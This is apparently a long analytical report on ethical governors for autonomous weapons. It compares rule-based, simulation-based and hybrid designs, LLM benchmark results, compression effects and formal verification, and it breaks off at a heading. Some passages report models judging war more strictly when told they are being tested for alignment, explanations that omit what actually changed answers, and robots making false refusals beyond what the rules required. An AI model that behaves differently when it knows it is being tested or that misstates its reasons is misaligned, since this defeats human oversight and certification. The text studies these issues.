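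The compliance score measures how often a plan respected a legal constraint when one applied. Three commercial models scored between 85.0% and 92.0%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Three large open models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%, and three small ones between 31.0% and 38.5%. DeepSeek V3 answered 94.8% of the ARMOR questions correctly, while the later V3.2 scored 82.2% for compliance in WARBENCH. This comparison only suggests a gap between answering questions correctly and respecting legal constraints in a plan, because the tests differ in many other ways.

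Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of violations, attacks on protected sites for 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19% and restricted weapons for 11%. If all nine models faced the same number of constraints, the three small ones committed about two-thirds of the violations, so these percentages mostly describe the weakest models. Those models often ordered strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The commercial models' errors were subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several objectives.

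Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happen because a model does not identify the constraint, since models that named more constraints also complied more often. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because larger models do better at both. A second run provides better evidence. When five models reasoned step by step before giving a plan, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, while tactical quality hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 92.0% to 94.5%, which removed nearly a third of its violations. Writing out the legal limits first seems to help a model apply rules it already contains.

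Even a realistic test may not predict how a model behaves in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The descriptions of the war varied in five ways, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. The average rating fell from 20.7 without that sentence to 7.3 with it, and it fell for all 20 models.

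The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the chance of success lost influence. The relative weight on civilian victims showed no clear overall increase. Starting a war is a different decision from approving a target, but the result is a reason for caution about certifying a governor by examination, because a model may apply stricter standards in an obvious test than on a mission.

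### Running the model on the weapon

A drone that may lose radio contact would have to carry its language model on board, which favours small models. Engineers often compress these further by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. WARBENCH measured the effect of this compression using a gaming laptop.

| Model | Compliance at 16 bits | Compliance at 4 bits | Time per decision at 16 bits | Time per decision at 4 bits |
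|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 31.2 s | 20.3 s |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 28.5 s | 18.4 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 26.8 s | 17.1 s |

Compression reduced compliance by 62% to 76% of its original value and tactical quality, which was already poor, by 21% to 45%. An engineer who checked only whether a compressed model could still write a plan would underestimate the damage from compression. The compressed models also met a five-second limit in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Speed may be less of a problem for a governor, because it could answer "permit" or "block" without writing a full plan.

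Missing information is harder to fix with better hardware. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactical quality when it had the whole scenario, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences removed, and 0.52 with 60% removed. Contradictory reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 at the 40% level. These scores measure the quality of the plans, not how often the plans broke the law.

How the models failed is still relevant to the law. When they had troop numbers but no information about terrain or nearby civilians, they often just compared the sizes of the two forces. They did not systematically become more cautious or ask for the missing facts. In effect, they made the closed-world assumption about civilians. When two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. If reports conflicted as they did before the Uruzgan attack, such a model would be less safe than a fixed rule to hold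 fire.

### Can it check someone else's plan?

The part of WARBENCH most relevant to a governor is a small side experiment that checked its automatic judges against human experts. Five models decided whether plans for 27 scenarios were lawful, once with the experts' checklists and once without.

The published rates imply that 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 were not. We can use these counts to work out the false permissions, which matter most for a weapon.

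| Average of five models | With a checklist | Without a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 88.9% | 71.1% |
| False refusals (lawful plans rejected) | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| False permissions (unlawful plans accepted) | 16% | 37% |

Although the sample is small, the large difference weakens the main argument for a rule reader, which is that a language model could apply the law to facts nobody had listed. Without a checklist, these models accepted more than a third of the unlawful plans. They did much better when experts had broken the law into specific questions, which is also a large part of the work Arkin's design requires. The models were still useful, because they could answer those questions from a plan in ordinary English.

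The closest thing to a language-model governor is the system in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulation, drones and ground robots guard a military checkpoint with four gates. One language model turns an order into commands for the robots. A "JudgeLLM" then checks the commands against written rules before the robots act, and checks afterwards that they did what they were supposed to. The rules include a ban on lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent.

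Gemma-2B, the smallest of the four models, succeeded on all ten test orders and took 4.17 seconds on average without a graphics processor. This is weak evidence of how it would perform as a governor. Only one order explicitly tested a violation, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which would leave the other gates unguarded, and none asked for lethal force. The same model planned and judged under different instructions, so if it misread a rule when planning, it could easily misread it again when judging. The main measure of success was the judge's own verdict, although Gemma-2B also scored 100% on a stricter measure.

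The system has a further weakness that any rule reader with a long rulebook might share. It gives the planning model only the three of its 30 rules that best match the wording of the order. One of its two measures of similarity divides the number of words shared by the order and a rule by the total number of distinct words in the two. The order to send everything to the east gate shares three words out of 16 with the rule about keeping an asset at each gate, a score of 0.19. But an order such as "Engage the vehicle at the north gate" would share no words with the rule that limits robots to observing and reporting if they suspect that non-combatants are present. If the system left that rule out, the model could not apply it, however good it was at interpreting law. This rulebook is short enough that an engineer could give the model all of it.

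Some rules can be checked without a language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) gave four models five numerical safety rules for a humanoid robot, such as not moving when a person is within half a metre. The models received scripted commands and made-up sensor readings in 40 sessions of 100 turns each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed almost no violations, but GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. An ordinary program that compared the measured distance with half a metre would never break that rule as long as the sensor was right.

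Some models also made false refusals, stopping the robot altogether when someone was within a metre, although the rules let it move at up to 30% of its top speed. Only Gemini consistently slowed the robot to the permitted speed. Bajrami and colleagues recommend ordinary programs for fixed limits and language models for rules that depend on context, such as not handing someone a knife blade-first. In a weapon, checking whether a target is inside the kill zone means applying a fixed limit, while recognising an unusual gesture of surrender depends on context.

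A model may also fail to connect a clear rule with what a camera shows. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues told models a robot's physical limits, for example that it could not lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The best model broke a stated limit in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%. Newer models have replaced these too, but a drone's governor would face the same kind of task with a worse view.

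Proportionality is difficult even for a model that knows the rule well. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, models scored low on proportionality analysis. In a Turkish prison case, they missed that prisons need a workable security system, which the court seems to have taken for granted. Human-rights law uses a different proportionality test from the law of war, but both rely on a sense of what is reasonable that judges and commanders rarely write down.

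Even if a language model answered correctly, using it would change who interprets the law. A lawyer could look up the distance that Arkin's governor counts as "near" a cultural landmark and object to it. If the rule just says "near", the language model in effect chooses a distance each time, and nobody can inspect that choice in advance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that leaving interpretation to a language model shifts authority to it and makes its users' own judgements harder to justify. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out what had changed their answers, so asking the model for its reasons is only a partial remedy.

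Nobody has published a test, even in simulation, in which a language model reviews a weapon's proposed attacks and can block them. The 27 plans are the best available substitute, but they cannot show how often a current model, working from a drone's own sensor data, would wrongly permit or wrongly refuse an attack.

### Can it predict what an attack will do?

In one WARBENCH scenario, a model identified a danger to civilians but missed the same danger in its own plan. Rebels hold a six-storey building in a capital city, and a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands behind it, across a shared courtyard. DeepSeek-V3.2 ruled out firing tank shells at the building because it could collapse onto the hospital, and stated that its plan was proportionate. Yet the plan had snipers shoot the fuel cans on the rebels' trucks, and its best case included a truck full of fuel and ammunition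 blowing up in the courtyard. Like Dennett's first robot, the model had every fact it needed but did not connect the explosion with the patients next door.

Tests of everyday accidents show a similar weakness. Jindal and colleagues wrote 319 scenarios based on American hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother. The best scores were 74% for whether the action would reduce the danger and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. A governor that simulates outcomes depends on these judgments because it compares actions.

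The models were also less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text. Accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5. A drone mostly has video, so results from written scenarios probably overstate how well the same model would predict harm from the air.

Errors accumulate when one effect leads to another. Suppose a bomb cuts a power line, a hospital loses electricity, its generator runs out of fuel and patients die. A language model that predicts each of these four steps correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole chain right only 66% of the time. A blast simulator would do worse, because it would always miss these deaths. The model could add possible effects to the simulator's list, and a person or a more precise program could then check them. An invented effect might cause a false refusal, but a missed one would leave the governor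 no worse than before, provided that nobody took its absence from the list as evidence of safety.

Research on military forecasting mostly concerns whole wars. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on the Middle East conflict that began in late February 2026, after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments in its first days, gave the models only the news available at each, and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked against events. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politics involving several parties with unclear intentions. The models tended to predict rapid containment at first and shifted later towards a longer regional conflict. These results suggest that models might predict a fuel shortage after a strike on a refinery better than they would predict an enemy commander's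 response. No published study has measured how well they predict the number of deaths from a particular bomb.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether two older models could predict escalation without being given any reports. In seven countries with little coverage, Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases, and it happened in 53. In four countries with heavy coverage, GPT-4o predicted none of the escalations that occurred. A governor that blocked attacks whenever the model predicted escalation would have blocked every attack in the first group and missed every escalation in the second, so the forecasts would not have helped it judge a particular attack.

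## Do hybrid governors combine the strengths or the weaknesses?

Encoded rules are safer for deciding whom a weapon may attack, while simulation better estimates the harm an attack will do. A hybrid governor uses both. Arkin's governor is one, because its collateral damage estimator predicts what each bomb would destroy. Engineers can combine rules and predictions in several ways, and the choice determines which takes precedence when they conflict.

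Designers can build a hybrid governor in at least four ways. Rules can remove options before an optimiser chooses among the rest. A simulator can predict the result of every option, and the governor can then use rules to compare the predictions. The governor can also add everything up into one weighted score, or it can rank the principles themselves and pick the plan whose violations are least serious. Researchers have tried all four on laboratory robots, in simulations or in worked examples, but only Arkin's simulated drone controlled a weapon.

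### Rules first, then optimisation

Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's governor applies its veto before it searches for the best weapon and release position. The search therefore never includes a forbidden target, however useful destroying it would be.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla et al., 2026) applies the same order to AI agents in general. Its design, GRACE, has three parts. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. The original agent, which may be a neural network, then picks the action that best serves its goal. Finally, a guard blocks that action if it does not belong to a permitted type.

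The guard is necessary because rules describe types of action, and the particular action a machine carries out may not belong to the right type. For example, dialling a certain number may or may not count as "report the danger". On a drone, the guard would have to establish that releasing the bomb from a given point is an attack on the convoy and not on the market behind it. Jahn and colleagues accept that such a check may be only probabilistic.

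Their worked example is an AI therapist. At first its moral module has a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranking rule to follow the patient's wishes. When a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, the module requires the therapist to keep the patient's location private, so the therapist does nothing. A human adviser objects that the therapist should have reported the danger, and the module adds a rule to report such dangers and ranks it above the privacy rule. The patient then asks the therapist not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about the patient's wishes, and neither outranks the other, so the module permits the therapist either to report the danger or not to, and the optimiser chooses.

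Neither step would be acceptable on a weapon without changes. The module learned its new rule only after a failure, and on a battlefield somebody might have died by then, although an army could use simulated failures instead. The second step is worse because the part of the program built to complete the mission would settle conflicts between rules that nobody has ranked. For example, one rule might require a drone to protect soldiers under fire while another requires it to spare the house the shots are coming from. Arkin's governor blocks firing in such cases, and an engineer could make GRACE do the same by allowing only non-lethal actions until a person has ranked the rules.

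Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs, one using reinforcement learning and one using language models. The researchers have not yet measured how reliably a full version follows its rules, or how much following them reduces its performance.

### Prediction first, then rules

Winfield's group reversed the order in 2019. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the Ethical Layer for NAO robots so that the simulator outputs several separate measurements for each option. These include how far the human ends up from danger, and how far the robot ends up from danger and from the destination it was ordered to reach.

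The program is designed to compare the options in pairs under Asimov's laws rather than add these measurements up. The measurement for a lower law matters only if the options tie on every higher one. Two options tie on a law if both are good enough, for example if both keep the human at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object. Without such a threshold, one extra centimetre between the human and the object would outweigh any order.

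In the rescue trial, the controller first suggested walking to either of the two objects in the arena. The simulator predicted that the human would reach the dangerous object in both cases, so a planner added three points on the human's path where the robot could intervene. The third was too close to the danger, and the robot chose the first because it was safer for itself than the second. The earlier formula for the Ethical Layer could protect the robot at the human's expense. Ranking the measurements separately prevents this.

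The group also made the robot less sensitive to bad forecasts by adding a low-ranking rule. Under this rule, while the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers a meeting point it will reach well before the human. With the rule and a smaller danger zone, the robot chose the second point and was standing in the human's path when the human arrived, instead of approaching from the side as it had before. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial of each of their five experiments, so they do not give an error rate.

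On a weapon, the governor's behavior would depend on what the top rule measured. If it counted civilian deaths, the governor would fire on the family's car to stop the rocket convoy. But because the measurements stay separate, a designer could instead have the top rule check whether the weapon is aimed at a civilian, with a value of 1 if it is and 0 if not. This check is not a forecast, and no number of lives saved could make up for a 1.

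The thresholds would also need to be set carefully, because they could lead the governor to ignore the duty to minimise harm. For example, if it counted any attack with fewer than five expected civilian deaths as good enough, it would treat an attack with four expected deaths and one with none as equal, and choose between them based on the mission's goal.

### Adding everything into one score

The e-puck robot chose its actions by a weighted sum, and two designs from 2026 do something similar. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a governor for robot arms, which appeared in March. A small language model reads a one-sentence description of a task and estimates the probability p that the task is unethical. The governor then calculates a risk score:

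R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U, the model's uncertainty, is 1 minus the larger of its two probabilities, and V is the variance of those probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

All three terms in the formula depend on p, because the model has only two possible answers, so they are not separate kinds of evidence. R rises whenever p rises, and it equals 0.4 when p is 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 on R therefore gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5 on p, and the other two terms add no caution.

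The researchers tested the language model on 2,782 sentences from a dataset of everyday moral judgements, and it was right 73% of the time. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, a false permission rate of 33%, and rejected 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, a false refusal rate of 22%. These results don't support their description of the governor as a conservative safety filter, which would make fewer false permissions than false refusals. The model also memorised its training examples, as its error fell on them while rising on new sentences. The tests of the robot arm used only written descriptions of simulated tasks.

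The other design, from May 2026, is better thought out. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter that changes the controller's plan as little as possible while reducing violations of rules. If the controller proposes action u₀, the filter picks the action u that minimises

(u − u₀)² + η × Ψ(u)

Here Ψ is the total severity of the violations, weighted by the importance of each rule, and η sets how strongly violations count against the original plan.

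Suppose a robot's controller proposes to drive one metre into a forbidden area, Ψ is the depth in metres, and η is 1. The best compromise is to stop half a metre inside, and η must be at least 2 to keep the robot out altogether. A weapon can only fire (u = 1) or hold fire (u = 0), so no such compromise is available. Cancelling a proposed shot carries a penalty of 1 and taking it carries a penalty of η × Ψ, so the filter allows every unlawful shot for which η × Ψ is below 1. A designer could set η high enough to block every unlawful shot, but the filter would then work as a prohibition.

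Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter in a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space, with 200 runs of each version.

| Version | Share of time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| Rules for each agent separately | 17.9% | 95.8% |
| Rules for pairs of agents as well | 3.1% | 92.2% |
| A rule for the whole group as well | 2.4% | 91.5% |

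In the second row, rules for each agent barely helped because the danger came from the agents' combined movements. In a drone fleet, a limit on civilian deaths per strike has the same weakness, while a rule for the whole fleet could restrict total civilian deaths. The filter also keeps a running total of violations, which Batzorig and colleagues call "mechanical guilt". This would not solve the problem by itself, because a strike within its own limit adds nothing to the total.

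Dennis and Fisher object to methods that maximise a single value because ethical reasoning usually has several aims, and adding them together makes it harder to see why the machine chose as it did. The objection is strongest for prohibitions. A sum is a reasonable way to compare four broken windows with six, but it also treats aiming at a civilian as a harm that a large enough benefit could outweigh.

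### Ranking the principles

Sometimes every option breaks a rule. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues) describes an early program for unmanned aircraft that carries out the most ethical plan available. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version, ETHAN.

ETHAN takes over only in exceptional situations, on the assumption that testing has made the aircraft's normal behaviour acceptable. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would break. ETHAN then selects the plan with the fewest and least serious violations. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes an emergency landing in which harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

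| Landing site | Principle at risk | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | First |
| Empty public road | Property | Joint second |
| Field with power lines | Property | Joint second |
| Field with people in it | People | Last |

This is easy to read and always produces a decision, which an aircraft running out of fuel needs. A weapon rarely has to act, because it can hold fire. A governor that always carries out the least bad plan would be dangerous on a weapon unless holding fire were always one of the plans and no other principle could make it rank below an unlawful attack.

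The second condition is harder to meet than it looks because ETHAN's definition of a principle covers both causing a bad result and allowing it. Firing on the family's car would cause deaths, and holding fire would allow the rockets to kill people in the town, so both plans would break the principle against harming people. To follow the law, a designer would have to write a separate principle against attacking civilians and rank it above the duty to protect them from others.

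A plain ranking also ignores quantity. A label such as "harms people" is the same for one person as for fifty unless the designer adds more detail. Dennis and Fisher say that researchers do not yet know how to attach the severity of an effect, or the uncertainty about it, to such labels.

GenEth, another system in their survey, is more flexible. It learns from professional ethicists how to choose between two options that differ on several features. For example, it might choose an option that gives a patient slightly more safety but much less privacy. Its choice depends on the size of each difference, so it could reject the same loss of privacy if the gain in safety were even smaller. A strict ranking with safety at the top would always choose the safer option. GenEth's flexibility suits a care robot. On a weapon, it would be useful for choosing between two lawful attacks, but the system could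 also learn to violate a prohibition in exchange for some other benefit.

### Double effect: intention as well as results

The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic theology, is an older way of combining rules and results. When an act has both good and bad effects, the doctrine permits some harm as a side effect that it would forbid as a means. The law of war similarly bans attacks on civilians but tolerates some civilian deaths in an attack on a military target.

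Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned the doctrine into a program. An act passes if:

- no rule forbids it
- its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount
- the agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones

A fifth condition, that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation at all, was too difficult to program.

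They tried it on two trolley problems in which a runaway tram is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the tram to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push one person in front of the tram to stop it. Both acts save two people and kill one. To find out whether the death is a means of saving the two people, the program deletes every statement that mentions the victim and checks whether they still survive. Switching the tram to an empty side track still saves them, so the program permits the switch. If there is nobody to push, the tram kills them, so the program forbids the push.

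*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA, a program that uses a different test. It uses a diagram of causes and effects to check whether the good effect would have happened without the bad one. HERA forbids a care robot from telling an old man that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises, because he would not exercise without the false belief. But it permits the crew of an overloaded boat to throw the heaviest person overboard to save three others. Throwing him out keeps the boat afloat whether or not he drowns, so the program treats his death as a side effect.

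The same reasoning would permit the shot at the family's car. The wreck stops the convoy, and it would block the road even if the family survived. If the designer has recorded only the deaths as bad, they count as a side effect, and fifty lives saved outweigh four lost. The other program's answer could depend on what the designer named the car. If the name is "car 7", deleting the family leaves the car in place, and their deaths count as a side effect. If the name includes the family's name, deleting the family also deletes the car, and their deaths count as a means.

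Either program would reject the shot if the designer had recorded attacking a civilian car as wrong in itself. So double effect does not replace the legal prohibition, and a weapons governor would need that prohibition as its first condition.

The doctrine can also forbid too much. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that uses a version of HERA's rules. When a fire starts at night, the house should turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. Because the lights were a means to the evacuation and had a negative value, the program ruled out the evacuation, which the designers had not expected. A drone's program could likewise rule out descending to check a house for children if someone had given flying lower a small negative value.

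Intention is the hardest part of the doctrine of double effect to transfer to a weapon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One does so to spare the person, while the other has learned to like killing dogs. Only the first complies with the doctrine, although both behave identically. To tell them apart, a checker needs access to the system's intentions, which it does not have if the system is a black box. The system could report its intentions, but the checker would have to trust the report. With a drone, the intention that matters may belong to a commander who chose a lawful target in order to harm the journalist next door, and nothing in the drone's program would reveal it.

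Both programs also depend on what their designers wrote down. Nallur notes that people have to build HERA's diagrams by hand and that the machine cannot change them when it receives new information. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their program cannot handle uncertainty, so it would have to treat a man who is 96% likely to be a fighter as if he were certainly one.

HERA can judge the same case by several principles, which would be useful in any governor. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot should hesitate and ask a person when the principles give different results. A governor could do this too, and hold its fire until somebody answers.

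Bringsjord's group has come closest to a military test. Bremner and colleagues describe its demonstration, in which a NAO robot guarding a prisoner of war must choose whether to hit back when attacked. The demonstration was simple and did not involve a weapon.

### Do two checks catch more mistakes?

The usual argument for a hybrid is that each part will catch the other's mistakes. Suppose a rule checker and a simulator each approve 10% of unlawful strikes and block 10% of lawful ones.

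| Arrangement | Unlawful strikes approved | Lawful strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve, independent errors | 1% | 19% |
| Both must approve, mostly shared errors | About 8% | About 12% |
| Either can approve, independent errors | 19% | 1% |

If the rule checker and the simulator make independent errors, requiring both to approve a strike lets through only 10% × 10% = 1% of unlawful strikes. It also blocks 19% of lawful strikes, because only 90% × 90% = 81% pass both tests.

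The errors are unlikely to be independent, because both parts use the same labels from the same perception system. If that system labels an ambulance as a troop carrier, the rule checker finds a lawful target and the simulator predicts a military gain. The third row shows the case where 8 of each checker's 10 percentage points of error come from such shared mistakes. About 8% of unlawful strikes then get through, only slightly better than the 10% with one checker. Out of 50 unlawful and 950 lawful proposals, adding the second checker would stop one more unlawful strike and block about 19 more lawful ones.

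A second source of information would help more than a second way of reasoning. If the simulator got its labels from a different sensor, or the rule checker got reports directly from analysts, the shared part might fall from 8 points to 2. The governor would then approve about 2.7% of unlawful strikes instead of 8%.

A hybrid can still catch mistakes unrelated to labels, because its two parts check different things in those cases. When the villagers run towards the burning lorry, the perception system may identify everyone correctly, but only the simulator predicts that they will be within range when the bomb lands.

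### Can a good forecast override a prohibition?

The last row of the table shows what happens if either part can approve a strike alone. Letting a good forecast override a prohibition has this effect, because the simulator can then approve a strike that the rule checker has blocked. If the two parts' errors are independent, the share of unlawful strikes that get through rises from 1% to 19%.

Overriding a rule is sometimes right. In Winfield's example of the hole, the robot drives into a person because a low-speed collision is less dangerous than a fall. A governor with an absolute rule against hitting people would let her fall. But the collision harms the same person it saves, and she would presumably agree to it if there were time to ask, whereas the family in the car would die for the benefit of other people. The law does not permit killing them for that purpose, whether the benefit is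 military advantage or other civilians' lives.

If justified exceptions are rare, even a fairly accurate simulator would usually be wrong when it recommended breaking the rule. Suppose that attacking civilians looks tempting in 1,000 situations but would save more lives than it took in only ten. A simulator that correctly identifies nine of those ten, but wrongly recommends an attack in 5% of the others, would recommend about 58 attacks. Only nine of them, or roughly 15%, would do more good than harm.

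The four ways of joining the parts differ most clearly in how they would treat the shot at the car.

| How the parts are joined | Would it fire on the car? | What it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then optimisation | No, if it recognises the car as civilian | Keeps prohibitions firm and uses forecasts to choose among lawful attacks |
| Prediction first, then rules | Yes if the top rule counts deaths, no if it bans aiming at civilians | Uses a forecast of every option, with priorities that people can read |
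| Weighted score | Yes, if the predicted benefit is large enough | Compares small differences in harm |
| Ranking of broken principles | No, if attacking civilians ranks as the worst violation | Finds the least bad plan when every plan breaks a rule |

For a weapon, the first arrangement is the best starting point, because its prohibitions hold even when a forecast is wrong. The other arrangements are useful within it. Once the rules have removed every unlawful target, a governor can use separate predictions to reject attacks that would do excessive harm, and a weighted score to choose between those that remain. The governor can then use a forecast to stop an attack that the rules permit, but never to approve one that they forbid. This arrangement can produce many false refusals, and it does not correct wrong labels.

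Not every constraint deserves this protection, however. Some are stricter than the law, and one of these, the ban on warning shots in Afghanistan, increased civilian harm. A forecast might have shown that the ban was doing damage. Arkin's constraints have a field for their origin, so a governor could treat prohibitions from the laws of war as final and send a commander its forecast whenever a rule of engagement seemed to be making things worse. The commander, not the governor, would decide whether to lift the rule. The origin field would have to be accurate, but in Arkin's prototype the rule about cultural landmarks is labeled as coming from the laws of war even though it blocks attacks that the law allows.

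## Can a governor be verified, audited and protected from tampering?

A firm prohibition protects people only if the governor applies it in every case and nobody changes it afterwards. Engineers can prove a lot about how a governor decides, but it is much harder to stop a weapon's owners from altering it.

### What a model checker proves

Testing covers some of the situations a program could meet, while a model checker covers all of them. For example, a controller for two traffic lights at a crossing must never let both be green at once. The checker starts from the controller's initial state and follows every change the controller could make until it finds no new states. It either finds a sequence that ends with two green lights or proves that there is none.

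This works only if the number of states is manageable. If positions are measured to the nearest millimetre, three robots in Winfield's rescue arena can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways. Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the consequence engine in Java and put it in a simulated five-by-five grid, where three agents can be arranged in at most 15,625 ways. The hole was in the middle, and a robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

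The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if it believed a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human never fell into the hole. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because a human could still fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot. In some of those cases, the robot could not reach the human in a straight line without falling in first.

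PRISM, a model checker that also calculates probabilities, calculated that human 1 never fell and human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875, or 23 times in 32. These figures come from a crude grid and are a poor guide to real robots, but the reason for them matters. At the start the robot could not detect that either human was in danger, so it moved to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there the hole blocked its way to human 2. The engine evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave only bad options later.

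The robot never failed to save a human it could reach, but human 2 usually fell. Similarly, a drone proven never to drop a large bomb while a less harmful weapon is available could still drop one after wasting all its small missiles.

A proof is also only as good as the requirement somebody wrote down. With the robot's beliefs abbreviated, the printed formula for the rescue is

□(danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen

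where □ means "always". Read literally, it covers only runs in which the human is in danger from the first step to the last. No such run exists, because a human has to move before the danger appears, so the formula would hold even for a robot that rescued nobody. The accompanying text gives the intended meaning, and the position of the bracket is presumably a slip. A model checker could confirm either version, but a person has to notice which one expresses the duty.

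Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, a human in a collision, the robot in the hole, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 altogether. In all of them, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action would too.

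This result is more useful for a governor because it does not depend on one small world. But it does not cover choices that affect different numbers of people, since each action could lead to at most one human fall and one human collision. If the engine counted people individually and used the scores from Winfield's example, three collisions would total 12 and one fall 10, so it would let one person fall to prevent three collisions.

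All these proofs take the simulator's predictions as given. They show that the engine chooses correctly if the predictions are right, and they would still be valid if the simulator were always wrong.

### The same limit for rules

Arkin's governor should be easier to check, because it bases its decisions on true-or-false assertions. A program could go through every combination of these assertions and prove that the drone never fires while the landmark prohibition is true. But at an unmapped cemetery the prohibition stays false, so the drone could bomb the funeral without contradicting the proof. The earlier proofs for unmanned aircraft that led to ETHAN have the same limit, since they show only that the aircraft never carries out a plan its software classifies as unethical when it has an ethical one.

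A proof also cannot show that a constraint matches the law. Arkin's landmark rule is stricter than the treaty, and his table allows unlimited collateral damage for the most important targets. A model checker could confirm that the program follows both the rule and the table exactly. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan would therefore hold responsible both the person who wrote each rule of engagement and the person who translated it into a form the machine can use.

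When a governor decides who may be attacked, a proof about a rule checker relies on fewer unproved assumptions than a proof about a simulator. The rule checker's proof depends on the sensed facts and the wording of the rules, while the simulator's depends on the sensed facts, the scores and the internal model. This advantage mostly disappears for proportionality, because the rule checker then needs a forecast too.

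### What can an investigator find out after a strike?

When Arkin's governor blocks a shot, it identifies the constraint responsible and can show the legal text behind it. But after a bad strike, an investigator needs to know why the governor allowed the attack, and the record would contain only one obligation marked true and a list of prohibitions marked false. If the bomb hit the unmarked warehouse full of patients, the log would show the hospital prohibition as false without showing whether the cameras had scanned the warehouse and detected no patients or had never scanned it. The governor would need to log "unknown" separately from "false" and keep the sensor data behind each assertion.

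A consequence engine could save the options it simulated, the predicted outcomes and their scores. An investigator might learn that the engine compared four release points and predicted two deaths at the one it chose. This is better evidence about proportionality, because the legal test depends on the harm the attacker could expect, and the engine made its forecast before anyone knew the result.

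Auditors can also check saved forecasts for many strikes together and detect systematic errors that a log of satisfied rules could not reveal. If the forecasts for 200 strikes add up to 150 civilian deaths and investigators count 400, the model probably underestimates harm, even if no single forecast looked unreasonable.

But scores can look more informative than they are. When the NAO robot obeyed an order to go to the dangerous table, its scores depended on the weight given to obedience, and an investigator would still have to ask the designers why they chose that weight. Storing every forecast could also be difficult, because the e-puck's engine could test 30 actions every half second, or 216,000 an hour. A weapon could keep only the forecasts that led up to a proposed attack, along with the exact version of the model, so that investigators could run them again.

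### Changing one line

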